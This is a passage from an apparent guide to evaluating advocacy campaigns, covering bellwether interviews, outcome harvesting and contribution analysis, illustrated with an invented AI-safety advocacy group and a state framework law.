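### Preschool, libraries and school reform

Halfway through the Californian campaign, *Preschool for California's Children* (Coffman, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) reported that advocates had firmly established preschool on the state's policy agenda. It also found that policymakers' support for expanding preschool had grown, having "only nominally existed before". The evaluators based these conclusions on bellwether interviews and other methods, including media tracking and grantees' reports.

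The sample also grew from 40 people in 2005 to more than 70 in 2008, because the evaluators added 30 local bellwethers. A fair comparison over time would leave those 30 out.

Even a clean comparison would not have shown who moved preschool up the policy agenda. In 2006, between the rounds, Californians voted on Proposition 82, which would have taxed wealthy residents to pay for preschool for every four-year-old. It failed, but *On The Cusp in CA* (2016) recounts that it drew national attention from advocates. A bellwether who knew more about universal preschool in 2008 than in 2005 might have learned it from the ballot campaign without ever encountering a Packard grantee.

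A firm place on the agenda did not bring a quick law either. The Packard Foundation's *Early Childhood Education in California* (2014) counts 417 grants from 2003 to 2012, worth $77.1 million. The programme's target date was 2013. California established universal preschool in 2021, according to a timeline from the Packard Foundation (2024), two years after a governor who made preschool a top priority took office. Any bellwether who said in 2005 or 2008 that the state would probably adopt it within five years was wrong.

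Mumford and Cook (2011), in *Bellwether Methodology*, presented two further uses of bellwether interviews to the American Evaluation Association. One was a before-and-after evaluation of a communication campaign for library funding, which targeted the public and, through them, local decision-makers. In the other, evaluators held the interviews before an education-reform campaign to help shape its messages and judge what progress was realistic.

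Their main practical lesson was about sampling. Cook writes that the evaluators drew up lists of bellwethers with their clients but had to settle partly for whoever was available, because the people listed were busy and some left office. Turnover matters most in a before-and-after design. If an election replaces half the officials on the list, mentions of the issue may rise because the campaign persuaded people or because the officials changed. The new officials are still the right people to interview if a funder wants to know where the issue stands on the agenda, but not if it wants to know whether the campaign changed minds.

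Interviews can also be accurate but of little use. Parker, in *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Preschool for California's Children*, describes how the evaluators struggled to tell programme officers anything they didn't already know. A programme officer who talks to people in the state capitol every week may well know where preschool stands on the policy agenda. For that officer, the most useful interviews are probably those with the half of the sample that has no connection to the issue.

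### What a shift among 20 people can show

Suppose an evaluator interviews 20 bellwethers before group A's campaign and 20 different ones after it. Five mention AI safety unprompted in the first round and 11 do in the second, so the share rises from 25 to 55 per cent.

With samples this small, chance alone can move the figures a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true shares that fit a sample. For x mentions among n people, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is:

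(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 of 20 this gives about 11 to 47 per cent, and for 11 of 20 about 34 to 74 per cent. Combining the two ranges by Robert Newcombe's method puts the change between roughly zero and 54 percentage points. If nothing had changed, a gap of 30 points or more in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. The result is suggestive, but a funder should not rely on it alone. With 40 people in each round, as many as the Californian evaluators interviewed in 2005, the same percentages would put the change between about 9 and 48 points, which would be much stronger evidence.

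Interviewing the same 20 people again would also make the measure more precise. If six of them newly mentioned AI safety and nobody dropped it, the probability of all six moving in the same direction by chance would be 1 in 32. But they would remember the first interview, so the evaluator could no longer conceal which topic the interviews were meant to measure.

These calculations assume the interviewees are a random sample of the state's influential people. Interviewing whoever was free that month does not produce a random sample, and the formula does not correct for this.

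It also matters who the new mentions come from. Suppose the 20 people in each round divide like this:

| Bellwethers | Mentioned AI safety before | Mentioned it after |
|---|---|---|
| With a special tie to AI | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| With no special tie | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Most of the growth is among specialists. A change in the wider agenda should show up among non-specialists, but the rise there, from one to three, is too small to interpret.

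A larger sample would settle whether the change was real, but not what caused it. Group B was also campaigning, and an accident at an AI company could have had the same effect without either group. Comparing the bellwethers' words with A's arguments helps somewhat. If several of them say that outside auditors should check the frameworks, and only A had proposed that, the idea probably came from A, either directly or through other people.

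### Asking about particular legislators and groups

The Harvard Family Research Project also devised policymaker ratings, in which at least three to five advocates score each legislator. They rate support from 1 (no sign of support) to 4 (a well-known champion who regularly takes the lead). They also rate influence from 1 to 4, based on six criteria such as seniority and membership of the majority party. A legislator who chairs a key committee would score 4 for influence on that basis alone, but perhaps only 3 for support after sponsoring a first bill on the subject. The advocates then rate their confidence in these scores from 1 to 3.

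In Coffman and Reed's example, advocates rated every member of both houses of a state legislature each year, along with local leaders such as sheriffs and big-city mayors. No bellwether sample covers a legislature so completely. The advocates mostly know what they need for the ratings from their daily work. The scores also depend largely on what legislators have done, which outsiders can partly check.

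The weakness is that the raters are the people whose work is under review, so they have reason to see progress. Advocates from one coalition also hear the same rumours, so averaging their scores will not remove a shared mistake. Coffman and Reed's confidence scale allows for politeness. Its lowest level covers cases where a legislator's staff feel pressure to be positive in a small meeting and say they "love the issue".

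That pressure is stronger when a funder phones legislative staff to ask about a particular grantee. If the funder asks L's chief of staff whether group A was helpful, the chief of staff loses nothing by saying yes and pleases a group whose help L may want again. The chief of staff may also be returning a favour, if A has publicly thanked L for leading on AI. Staff can also play down A's part to give L the credit.

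Policymakers can still tell an evaluator things that nobody else can. *State Policy-Makers' Views on the Role of Consumer Advocates* describes interviews that the research firm Mathematica held with policymakers about consumer advocates in 12 states, for a health-coverage programme. In *Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations*, Foster, Harrington and colleagues (2016) write that interviews with policymakers showed how their perceptions of the advocates and the advocates' influence had changed, but that some ambiguity is inevitable even with comprehensive data. Such interviews are fairly good evidence of a group's reputation, which is what Teles and Schmitt want funders to judge. They are weaker evidence that the group changed a particular decision, so an evaluator checking a specific claim needs to ask narrower questions.

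A funder can reduce the effect of politeness on the answers by borrowing from the bellwether method. The caller can ask L's staff whom they turn to with questions about AI, without mentioning A, and note whether they name it. The bellwether question about a policy's main advocates also leaves respondents to name groups unprompted. Both questions favour visible groups. If A did its best work in private meetings with L's staff, the transport chair may never have heard of it.

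### When an issue is already prominent

In 2026 an evaluator could easily find influential people who mention AI. Nearly every state with a legislative session that year introduced bills on it, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association. If 18 of 20 bellwethers name AI before A's campaign begins, the count can rise by only two, however well A does.

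The mentions would also refer to very different things. The bills Jones describes cover chatbots, digital watermarks and replicas of real people as well as safety guardrails. As of September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly take up before the midterm elections was one about electricity costs, so a bellwether who named AI that month may have had that measure in mind.

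The evaluator therefore has to ask about specific proposals. After the open question about the agenda, the interviewer can ask which AI bills the person expects to reach a vote in the next session. The person then knows that the interview is about AI but not which bill A supports, much as the Californian interviewees knew that theirs was about education but not that it was about preschool. The interviewer can then read out several proposals, with safety frameworks in the middle of the list, and ask how familiar and how likely each one is. The other proposals serve as a rough comparison. If bellwethers' expectations rise for frameworks and stay flat for watermarking, growing attention to AI in general is a poor explanation for the rise.

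Bellwether interviews should ask separately how important an issue is and how likely policy action is, because an issue can be prominent without making progress. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected AI regulation to be a big priority for the new Congress and to meet stiff opposition from the Trump administration. A well-informed bellwether could therefore put AI first on the agenda and still give a particular federal bill little chance of becoming law.

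Bellwethers can also pick up ideas from other states. Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring independent audits of certain large AI developers, and a bellwether in A's state who brings up outside auditors could have got the idea from there. The match with A's briefing would then be weaker evidence of A's influence. The interviewer can ask where the person first came across the idea, though few people will remember reliably.

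No evaluator appears to have published a bellwether study of AI policy. Researchers have interviewed people about AI policy, but they usually chose them for their specialist knowledge. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular invited 30 senior people in AI and security to an initial interview, and five took part. At that rate, an evaluator would have to invite 120 people to get 20 interviews, and a small state may not have 120 people who qualify as bellwethers.

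## Outcome harvesting, which works backwards from observed changes

Bellwether interviews can show that AI safety has moved up a state's agenda, but they are a poor way to find out whether a particular group contributed to a particular bill. Outcome harvesting, which works backwards from changes that have already happened, is better suited to that question. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed the method with colleagues in the 2000s. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) compares it to forensic science, because the investigator starts from a result and looks for evidence of what produced it.

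Evaluators more often start from the plan and check which of its intended results occurred. That works badly when advocates change course, because the original plan will not include much of what they later achieve. Outcome harvesting would still pick up those results, along with any that nobody intended. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting*, a page on a reference site for evaluators, recommends the method when a sizeable share of the results is likely to be unplanned, but advises against it for projects that closely follow a theory of change. Most campaigns belong in the first group, though a short push for one bill with a fixed voting date is closer to the second.

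### The six steps

The harvester and the people who will use the findings first agree on a question to answer. For the framework law, it might be "Which changes in the state's AI policy did A's work influence during the grant, and which of A's tactics are worth paying for again?" They also decide how much detail they need and what evidence they would find credible.

In the second step, the harvester reads A's reports, press releases and other records, and drafts a short statement of each change that A seems to have influenced. The harvester sends the drafts to A's staff with queries in the margin. In the third step, the staff correct the drafts and add changes missing from the records. This usually takes several rounds, because people used to reporting their own actions find it hard to describe what somebody else did differently.

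The fourth step is substantiation, in which the harvester checks statements with knowledgeable people outside A. The fifth is analysis, in which the harvester sorts the outcomes by year, by objective or by the kind of person who changed, and looks for patterns. For example, three minor outcomes might turn out to form a chain, in which a request for draft text led to a bill and the bill led to a hearing.

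Finally, the harvester helps the funder and grantee use the answers. Wilson-Grau and Britt think harvesters should suggest points for discussion but seldom recommend action, because harvesters don't know the budgets, politics and legal constraints that also affect the decision. This may frustrate a funder who wants a recommendation on whether to renew a grant.

### A bad outcome statement and a good one

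An outcome statement has three parts. The first describes who changed what, when and where. The second explains how the grantee contributed, and the third explains why the change matters. Here are two attempts at an outcome statement for the invented law.

| Part | Bad statement | Good statement |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Awareness of AI risk grew among legislators, leading to a landmark safety law. | On 14 March, L introduced a bill in the state legislature requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Its definition of a "dangerous capability" is nearly identical to one that A had sent L's office. |
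| Contribution | A campaigned tirelessly and held 12 meetings. | A met L's policy adviser on 2 and 16 February. At the second meeting the adviser asked for a definition that a court could apply, and A emailed one on 20 February. |
| Significance | This is a historic win for safety. | Developers have to test only for capabilities that fit the definition, so its wording sets the scope of the law. |

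Nobody could check the bad statement, because it names no legislator or date and gives a count of meetings as if that explained the law. Wilson-Grau and Britt would also reject "awareness grew", because they count a change in attitude only if somebody acted differently as a result.

The good statement is much narrower. It covers only A's contribution to the definition and leaves open why L decided to sponsor a bill. But an outsider can check it by comparing the bill with the email of 20 February and asking the adviser about the meeting. A second statement could cover something that did not happen, such as L turning down the trade association's amendment to exempt most developers. Wilson-Grau and Britt accept such non-events as outcomes, though they admit that non-events are awkward to phrase as changes.

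### Checking the statements with outsiders

To substantiate a statement, the harvester shows it to someone who knows about the change but is independent of the grantee. Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest a form on which this person rates their agreement with the description of the change and with the description of the grantee's part in it. For each, they choose "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree", and they can add comments. The sample statement is about a women's rights defender whom Iran released after five months in prison, and about AWID, an international association that had coordinated the groups seeking the release. Far more people could confirm the release than could confirm what AWID had done.

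Documents have the same limitation. The text of L's bill proves that L introduced it and what it contained. It doesn't prove that the adviser copied the definition from A's email, since the adviser and A might both have taken it from another state's law. In a draft guide, *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool*, a group of practitioners led by Carmen Wilson-Grau advise using existing documents to check facts but warn that these seldom settle the question of contribution (Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025). They say the harvester has to consult a person about that.

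The adviser knows best where the definition came from but, like any legislative staffer whom a funder calls about a grantee, has reasons to be polite. A lawyer in the legislature's drafting office may have handled the same text and owes A nothing. Group B competes with A for credit and donors, so its agreement that the wording came from A would be stronger evidence than a friend's.

Often, though, the grantee names the people who are asked to verify its outcomes. In a Cambodian harvest that Wilson-Grau and colleagues describe, each partner organisation named two or three people for its outcomes, and the harvesters picked one at random to phone. They checked all 17 outcomes this way. The random choice makes it harder to prepare a witness, but the partner still chose every candidate.

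To check an outcome, Wilson-Grau and colleagues recommend contacting two or three people, expecting one or two to reply. If there are too many outcomes to check them all, they would choose according to the purpose of the harvest. They would check statements that someone doubts or disputes if a donor wants accountability, and statements where the team's own part is unclear if the team is revising its theory of change. Staff who harvest outcomes only to monitor their work needn't check them after every round.

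Checking the doubtful statements finds mistakes efficiently, but it doesn't show how common mistakes are in the rest. To estimate that, a funder also needs a fairly large random sample. If 20 statements drawn at random from a large harvest all prove accurate, the share of faulty ones could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The adviser's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ticking "fully agree" shows only that the adviser sees nothing wrong with a statement that A and the harvester wrote together. The adviser might never have mentioned A without being shown the statement, and might think the definition would have been much the same without A. A harvester can learn more by asking how the definition got into the bill before showing the adviser the statement.

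Evaluators often don't take this precaution. In *The effectiveness of support to lobby and advocacy*, Waddington, Umezawa and White (2023) reviewed the final evaluations of 32 programmes funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. Outcome harvesting was the most common method in these evaluations. They found that interviewers often asked about the programme first and only then about what had been achieved and why, which steers people towards crediting the programme.

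Disagreement also needs interpreting, because someone may tick "disagree" when a statement omits group B, even if every sentence in it is true. Wilson-Grau and colleagues tell teams to decide in advance what they will do if an outsider rejects a statement and its author stands by it, or if two outsiders contradict each other. If the purpose is to judge the grantee, the author shouldn't be allowed to improve the statement after seeing the reply, but if the purpose is learning, the author and the outsider can discuss and revise it. Wilson-Grau and Britt would report conflicting accounts side by side instead of negotiating a version that everyone can accept.

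### Two harvests at Oxfam Novib

Oxfam Novib, the Dutch member of the Oxfam federation of charities, commissioned one of the best-known harvests. Majot, Richert and Wilson-Grau's *Outcome "Harvesting"* (2011) evaluated Oxfam Novib's Global Programme for 2005 to 2008, which spent €22 million on 38 organisations working on livelihoods and political participation. Wilson-Grau and Britt report nearly 200 outcomes from 30 of the organisations, but BetterEvaluation reports more than 300.

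Causal Map (2026), a company that is designing software to help analyse harvests, went back to the evaluation report. It found that the evaluators had tried to substantiate every other outcome, 112 in all, which implies a total of about 224. The attempts ended as follows:

| Result | Outcomes | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully substantiated | 30 | 27% |
| Partially substantiated | 21 | 19% |
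| Mixed replies | 12 | 11% |
| Disagreement | 3 | 3% |
| Nobody could be reached | 46 | 41% |

Of the 66 outcomes that drew a reply, outsiders fully confirmed fewer than half but rejected only three. Causal Map offers two explanations for the few rejections. The statements may have been accurate, or people the grantees nominated may rarely contradict them. Nobody compared these replies with those of people chosen by someone else, so it's unclear which explanation is correct. The 46 failures to get a reply are also a concern, since a person who doubts a grantee's claim may be less inclined to answer.

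The evaluators cautioned against comparing numbers of outcomes, because each organisation had put forward only some of the ten outcomes it considered most significant. The work was also time-consuming. The evaluators budgeted an average of 11.5 hours for each organisation, and some organisations spent two to four times as long on it as the evaluators did.

In a later Oxfam Novib programme, the evaluators chose their own witnesses. From 2016 to 2020, Oxfam Novib and SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, supported advocacy in 17 countries. Staff harvested outcomes throughout, and recorded 682 for the work on the right to food alone. For the final evaluation, Oxfam Novib's *Paper Tiger, Roaring Dragon* (2021), an outside team selected 22 sets of related outcomes, partly by looking for large claims with weak evidence. It then sought people with no stake in the programme, including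 officials the advocates had tried to influence.

Several claims held up well. For example, Uganda's president twice refused to sign a bill on genetically modified crops. The evaluators found that he had used arguments from a position paper by the programme's partners, and they rated the programme's contribution as strong.

In Cambodia, two outcomes were real, but the programme's explanation of them was doubtful. The education ministry's budget had increased, but staff left out major contributors to the increase. The finance ministry published more budget information in 2016, but the programme was only starting up that year and is unlikely to have played a large part. An evaluator who checked only whether the changes occurred would have accepted both claims.

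This checking also had gaps. Most Ugandan officials and politicians didn't respond to interview requests because an election was approaching, so the evaluators assessed the programme's influence on social spending without hearing from anyone in government. They also stated that the programme had contributed to 384 changes in policy and political will on the right to food, but that total came largely from staff records, and they had not designed their sample to be representative. Given what they found in Cambodia, the programme's part in some of these changes was probably overstated.

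### No record of failed attempts

An outcome harvest can't provide a success rate because it doesn't count attempts. Suppose one group asked 20 legislators to support safety frameworks, another asked three, and each won over two. Both harvests would list two outcomes, although the first group succeeded a tenth of the time and the second two-thirds of the time.

Practitioners reply that they never offered a success rate. Wilson-Grau and Britt write that "no harvest is expected to be exhaustive". The evaluators of Oxfam Novib's Global Programme agreed with their client not to compare planned outcomes with actual ones, and reworded a question in their instructions that implied such a comparison. Leaving out the comparison is reasonable if plans are bound to change. If a few large successes can make up for many failures, as Teles and Schmitt believe, a funder also has some reason to care less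 about the success rate. But a funder deciding whether to give A another $1 million has to guess how often A's efforts will succeed, and a list of past successes is little help.

Some harvesters try to make the list more complete. In a harvest of a tax justice programme run by ActionAid Denmark, a development charity, participants reviewed the full list at the end of their workshop, named areas where outcomes seemed to be missing, and added more outcomes the following week. According to Causal Map, the evaluation's claim to be representative was based on this exercise. The exercise probably did recover successes that people had forgotten, but it would still have left out failed attempts, because they are not outcomes.

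### Grantees choose, and bad news is scarce

The harvester depends on the grantee to report what changed. Wilson-Grau and Britt defend this by arguing that the people who did the work know it best, and they rely on documents and substantiation to keep those people honest. These checks can catch false statements but are much less useful for finding omissions, because nobody asks an outsider about an outcome the grantee left out.

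The Dutch evaluations suggest that omissions are common. Waddington and colleagues counted 318 policy outcomes in the evaluations whose findings they trusted most. Of these, 299 (94 per cent) were positive, 12 neutral and seven negative. Advocacy doesn't succeed that often, and they concluded that the evaluations were clearly biased towards outcomes that programmes had achieved. Some evaluators told them that they had tried to limit such biases but hadn't described this in their reports.

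Wilson-Grau and Britt concede that grantees are less likely to remember and report harm. They advise harvesters to ask directly for negative outcomes, and to warn grantees that readers of an entirely positive list will infer either that the claims aren't credible or that the group takes too few risks. This can work if the funder doesn't punish grantees for candour. BetterEvaluation describes a harvest of 46 outcomes from a project with women garment workers in Bangladesh. The harvest found that encouraging the workers to make demands of their employers had put the women at considerable risk.

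For group A, a negative outcome might be that L's bill gave the legislature an excuse to drop a stricter one. A's staff might not know this, or might not think they had caused it. The sponsor of the stricter bill would be much more likely to mention it, so the harvester should interview some people who wanted something different from A. Waddington and colleagues found that few evaluations clearly did this. Only three included a map of the people with a stake in the issue, which would have shown whose views were missing.

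### A confirmed contribution has no size

Even if L's adviser fully agrees that A supplied the definition, the funder doesn't know how much difference A made. An honest outsider could tick "fully agree" whether the campaign had raised the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points or only two. Many evaluations don't even establish that there was a contribution. In the larger of the two Dutch funding schemes, the programme's contribution was unclear for 69 per cent of outcomes.

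The usual reply is that asking what share of a change one party caused misunderstands how policy change happens. Wilson-Grau and Britt list the search for attribution among common mistakes in harvesting, because an advocate's influence is usually partial and indirect. Clients may not expect a figure either. Causal Map read the questions that Oxfam Novib, ActionAid Denmark and a third organisation had set for their harvests, and found none about how much of the change was due to the funder.

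In ActionAid Denmark's harvest, the advocates rated their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage, and most ratings were above 60. The evaluator lowered some where there was little documentary evidence. Outsiders then rated 18 outcomes and gave a lower figure than the advocates on only three. The largest gap was 50 per cent against the advocates' 90. Causal Map points out that the advocates had nominated these outsiders. It is also hard to say what an 80 per cent contribution to a law means. If a second group rated its own contribution to the same law at 70 per cent, the total would be 150 per cent. The later Oxfam Novib evaluation used ratings of weak, medium and strong, which are vaguer but don't imply false precision.

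### Comparing the harvest with a dated list

A funder can recover part of the denominator by registering the intended outcomes before the grant. Causal Map proposes sorting harvested outcomes against a list of objectives declared in advance, so that an objective with no outcome appears as an empty cell. Suppose A's bill became law, as in the scoring example, but L left out the requirement for outside auditors:

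| Registered before the grant | Harvested outcome |
|---|---|
| L introduces a bill requiring frameworks | L introduced it on 14 March |
| The bill requires outside auditors | None |
| The bill becomes law | The legislature passed it in October |
| Not registered | L turned down the trade association's exemption |

An ordinary harvest would record the three changes and not mention auditors. By comparing it with the list, the funder can see that two of the three intended outcomes occurred and which one did not. The last row shows the benefit of harvesting, since a funder who checked only the list would have missed the exemption that A helped to stop.

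An empty cell can mean that the change didn't happen or that nobody thought to report it, so the harvester has to look into each one. The list also covers only the attempts that A foresaw. If A spent the summer trying and failing to persuade the governor's office to issue an order on AI testing, that failure will appear only if A added the attempt to its log of revisions at the time. Likewise, the unregistered success in the last row may be one of several unplanned efforts, the rest of which failed and went unrecorded. A can also improve its success rate by registering outcomes that were likely anyway, so the list needs a probability beside each entry.

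The log therefore needs an entry for each new effort and each change of plan. At the end of the grant, the harvester would go through the entries and ask what became of each.

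## Contribution analysis and its six steps

In contribution analysis, the evaluator writes out how the grantee's work is supposed to have led to an outcome, checks each link against evidence, and asks what else could have produced the same result. Outcome harvesting can confirm that group A had a part in a change, but it has no step devoted to testing other explanations.

The evaluator John Mayne introduced contribution analysis in a 1999 discussion paper for Canada's Office of the Auditor General, and then in a journal article, *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). Public managers increasingly had to account for results, but their performance figures could show only that an outcome had improved, not why. *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011) describes how Mayne's ambitions for the method grew. At first he wanted to build a credible "performance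 story", mostly from data that agencies already collected, and he accepted that experiments were the best way to establish cause. By 2011 he was recommending contribution analysis for complex programmes where experiments are impossible, and arguing that it could support causal claims by itself. The procedure changed much less. Mayne condensed the nine elements of his 1999 paper into six steps in 2001, and later made only slight changes to them.

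### The six steps applied to the framework law

The law and the evaluation in this example are both invented. The legislature passes L's bill in October, and in November the funder hires an evaluator to find out what A contributed.

Step 1 is to set the causal question. "What did our $1 million achieve?" is too broad to test. Kane and Levine (2018), in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, show how to narrow such a question. For example, they ask separately how far the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network, a coalition for reforming American foreign aid, contributed to the issuing of President Obama's 2010 directive on global development, to its content, and to the main changes that followed. The answers could easily differ, since a coalition may shape the text of a directive that a president would have issued anyway.

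For L's bill, the evaluator chooses to ask whether A's work contributed to L's decision to introduce a framework bill, and whether it contributed to the bill's definition of a "dangerous capability". The evaluator and the funder also agree on how confident they need to be in the answers.

In step 2, the evaluator sets out the theory of change, the risks to it and the rival explanations. If A registered its theory before the grant, the evaluator can start from that record and mainly has to add the rival explanations.

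Mayne distinguishes influencing factors from alternative explanations. An influencing factor strengthens or weakens the process in the theory. For example, news of an accident at an AI company might make L's staff more willing to read A's briefing. An alternative explanation is a separate process that could have led to the same outcome without A. The evaluator lists three:

- L had decided to sponsor a bill before hearing from A.
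- Group B persuaded L.
- L's staff took the definition from another state's law.

Step 3 is to gather the evidence that already exists, such as A's emails and calendar, the text of the bill and any harvested outcome statements. Kane and Levine advise starting with the people closest to the campaign, who know the most about it. But this means the evaluator hears the advocates' version of events first.

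In step 4 the evaluator assembles a first contribution story and looks for its weak points. The draft story is that A persuaded L's office that the state needed a framework law, and then supplied the law's central definition. The evaluator sets out the evidence for each link:

| Link | Evidence for it | Weak point | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convinced L's staff that voluntary promises were too weak | A's notes of meetings on 2 and 16 February | The only account is A's | Weak |
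| The staff persuaded L to sponsor a bill | L introduced it on 14 March, about six weeks after A's first meeting | L may have decided earlier | Weak |
| The staff used A's definition | A emailed it on 20 February, and the bill's wording is nearly identical | Both may come from another state's law | Medium |

In step 5, the evaluator seeks more evidence, especially about the weak links and the rival explanations. She searches other states' laws and finds no similar wording. The legislature's drafting office has a record showing that L's office asked for a framework bill on 12 January, before A published its briefing and three weeks before A's first meeting. A lawyer there remembers that the first draft listed three kinds of weapon, and that L's adviser replaced the list with the present definition on 23 February. Group B's director says B asked L for a bill in December but never worked on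 the definition.

In step 6 the evaluator revises the story. The new version is that before hearing from A, L had decided to introduce a framework bill, perhaps because group B had asked for one, and that A supplied the definition, which replaced a narrower one. This claim is smaller than the one in the first draft but better supported. If parts of it were still doubtful, the evaluator would return to step 4.

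The date of the drafting request was the main evidence here. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing dates in this way to rule out rival explanations, because a change that came before its supposed cause cannot be due to it. The same check can also rule out the grantee's own claim if the change came before the grantee's work.

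### Mayne's conditions and grades of claim

Mayne lets an evaluator infer a contribution when four conditions hold. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, summarises them:

- **Plausibility.** The programme has a reasoned theory of change.
- **Fidelity.** The programme carried out its activities.
- **A verified theory of change.** Evidence gives the evaluator confidence that the expected chain of results occurred.
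- **Other influences accounted for.** The evaluator has assessed the other factors, and has either shown that they made no significant contribution or recognised their relative contribution.

A's claim that it supplied the definition meets these conditions fairly well. Its claim that it persuaded L fails the third condition, because L's office had asked for a bill before the supposed persuasion.

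Two of the conditions don't fit advocacy well. Good advocates drop activities that aren't working, so the evaluator has to judge whether A followed its latest plan, not its original one. The condition about other influences is easy to meet superficially. An evaluator could write that "group B also played an important role" and claim to have recognised B's contribution without speaking to anyone at B. Mayne's 2011 version is formally stricter. According to Dybdal and colleagues, it also requires the evaluator to disprove alternative explanations, which makes five conditions.

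The 2011 version also grades contribution claims by how much of the theory the evidence covers:

| Grade | What the evaluator has to show | For group A |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A theory of change exists and the expected outputs appeared | A published its briefing and met L's staff |
| Direct influence | The immediate results also occurred, and evidence suggests the programme was instrumental in them alongside other factors | L's staff replaced their definition with A's |
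| Indirect influence | Evidence also supports at least the key parts of the rest of the theory, up to some of the later outcomes | Because of the definition, developers test for capabilities they would otherwise have ignored |

A claim of "indirect influence" needs the most evidence because it covers results that the grantee can't affect directly, even though the name makes it sound like the weakest grade. A minimalist claim provides hardly any evidence of influence, because the evaluator relies on outputs and assumes the rest of the theory holds. A funder who reads that a "contribution analysis" found a contribution should ask which grade of claim the evaluator is making.

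### The causal package

These conditions are based on a view of causation that Mayne adopted in 2012, according to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026). In this view, outcomes result from causal packages, which are sets of causes and conditions that together are enough to produce them. A programme is a contributory cause if it is a necessary part of such a package.

The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who in 1974 called this kind of cause an INUS condition. The letters stand for an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Suppose the state could have got a framework law in either of two ways:

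(workable definition **and** L's sponsorship **and** chamber's deference to its committee) → law

(governor's backing **and** a mass campaign by group B) → law

The definition is insufficient because it could not pass a bill by itself. It is a necessary part of the upper package if L's colleagues would have rejected a bill that courts could not apply. The package is sufficient because the bill passes with all three parts in place, but it is unnecessary because the governor and group B could have produced a law without it.

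This explains why several groups can all truthfully say that they contributed to the same law. It also means an evaluator has to establish that every part of the package was present and that the other parts would not have been enough without the grantee's.

Mayne wrote that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". But whether the rest of the package would have been enough is a counterfactual question, though a narrower one than whether the law would have passed without A. It can also be hard to answer. The bill may have needed a workable definition, but if L's adviser could have written an adequate one in an afternoon, it did not need A to supply it. The evaluator should ask the drafting lawyer, who might know whether the office was likely to improve its list of weapons without help.

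Even a sound claim of this kind doesn't establish what would have happened without the funder's grant. If both packages were complete, A was a contributory cause of the law, but the law would have passed without A.

Nielsen and Lemire find traces of four accounts of causation in Mayne's writings, including one based on probability and another based on the mechanisms that connect cause and effect. They point out that he was a practitioner who worked out the theory afterwards, in exchanges with critics. Because he drew on several accounts, two evaluators who both report a "contribution" may mean different things by it.

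### What happened when evaluators used it on advocacy

Kane, Levine and colleagues have done more than most to adapt the method to advocacy. Their 2017 brief draws on five cases from American state and national policy, and their 2021 article covers two advocacy cases. They found that contribution analysis helped them reason carefully about evidence and involve the people whose work they were evaluating. They also value it because it makes evaluators look for alternative explanations, which guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

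Answering the three questions about the foreign aid directive can require a lot of evidence. An evaluator needs to hear from officials who know what the White House was already planning to judge whether the coalition helped bring the directive about. The evaluator can judge the coalition's effect on the content by comparing its proposals with the final text. The changes that followed depend on what government agencies did later, when many other people were also influencing them. So the evidence will often be strongest for the coalition's effect on the content, as it was for A's definition.

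Kane and Levine give some cautions specific to advocacy. An evaluator should interview policymakers where possible, but first consider whether the interview could harm the campaign. If the evaluator asks L's adviser in February whether A is influential, the adviser may start to wonder what else A's funder wants. They also warn that the work takes time and needs access to both advocates and policymakers, and they stress diplomacy.

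For the final revision, they suggest removing details that are no longer relevant, which makes the story more persuasive. They also tell evaluators to present the evidence against the claim, but removing details is risky because an evaluator who wants a clean narrative may cut the rejected explanations first. A funder can't judge how well the evaluator tested an explanation that the report leaves out, so it is better to keep such details in an appendix.

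Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, is more open about how far practice falls short of the method. Hopkins led five advocacy evaluations at Itad, an international development consultancy. Each covered a portfolio of organisations, lasted 6 to 18 months and had a team of fewer than ten people. The teams could not fully carry out the six steps and never took them in sequence. When the presenters at the UK Evaluation Society's 2019 conference asked an audience of evaluators and people who commission evaluations whether they had managed this, nobody raised a hand. Hopkins therefore often prefers to say that Itad's approach "draws on" contribution analysis.

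The reasons were mostly mundane. Key people were available only after the team had finished most of its analysis, and clients were too busy to help build a good theory of change. In Germany, the evaluators wanted a member of parliament to verify their findings, but there had just been an election, and the parties were negotiating a coalition throughout the data-collection period. Without the interview, the evaluators rightly softened some of their conclusions, so the strength of the final claim depended partly on the timing of the election.

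Taking the steps out of order does little harm. Dybdal and colleagues, who tried the method on two Danish programmes for families, found that steps 2 and 3 effectively coincide, because nobody can judge whether a theory is robust without looking at the existing evidence. Leaving work out is more serious, particularly in step 5. Hopkins writes that by then everyone is tired and inclined to accept the first draft. Checking every link in the theory and in its rivals is also expensive, and evaluators rarely have enough money to look closely at more than a handful of alternatives.

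Hopkins's answer is to decide early how much evidence is enough for each part of the story. The goal is a reasonable account based on evidence, not an objective "truth". All five evaluations were meant to help clients update their strategies, and a reasonable account may well be enough for that. It is less satisfactory for accountability, where the funder needs to know whether the story is true.

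### The tendency to confirm the first story

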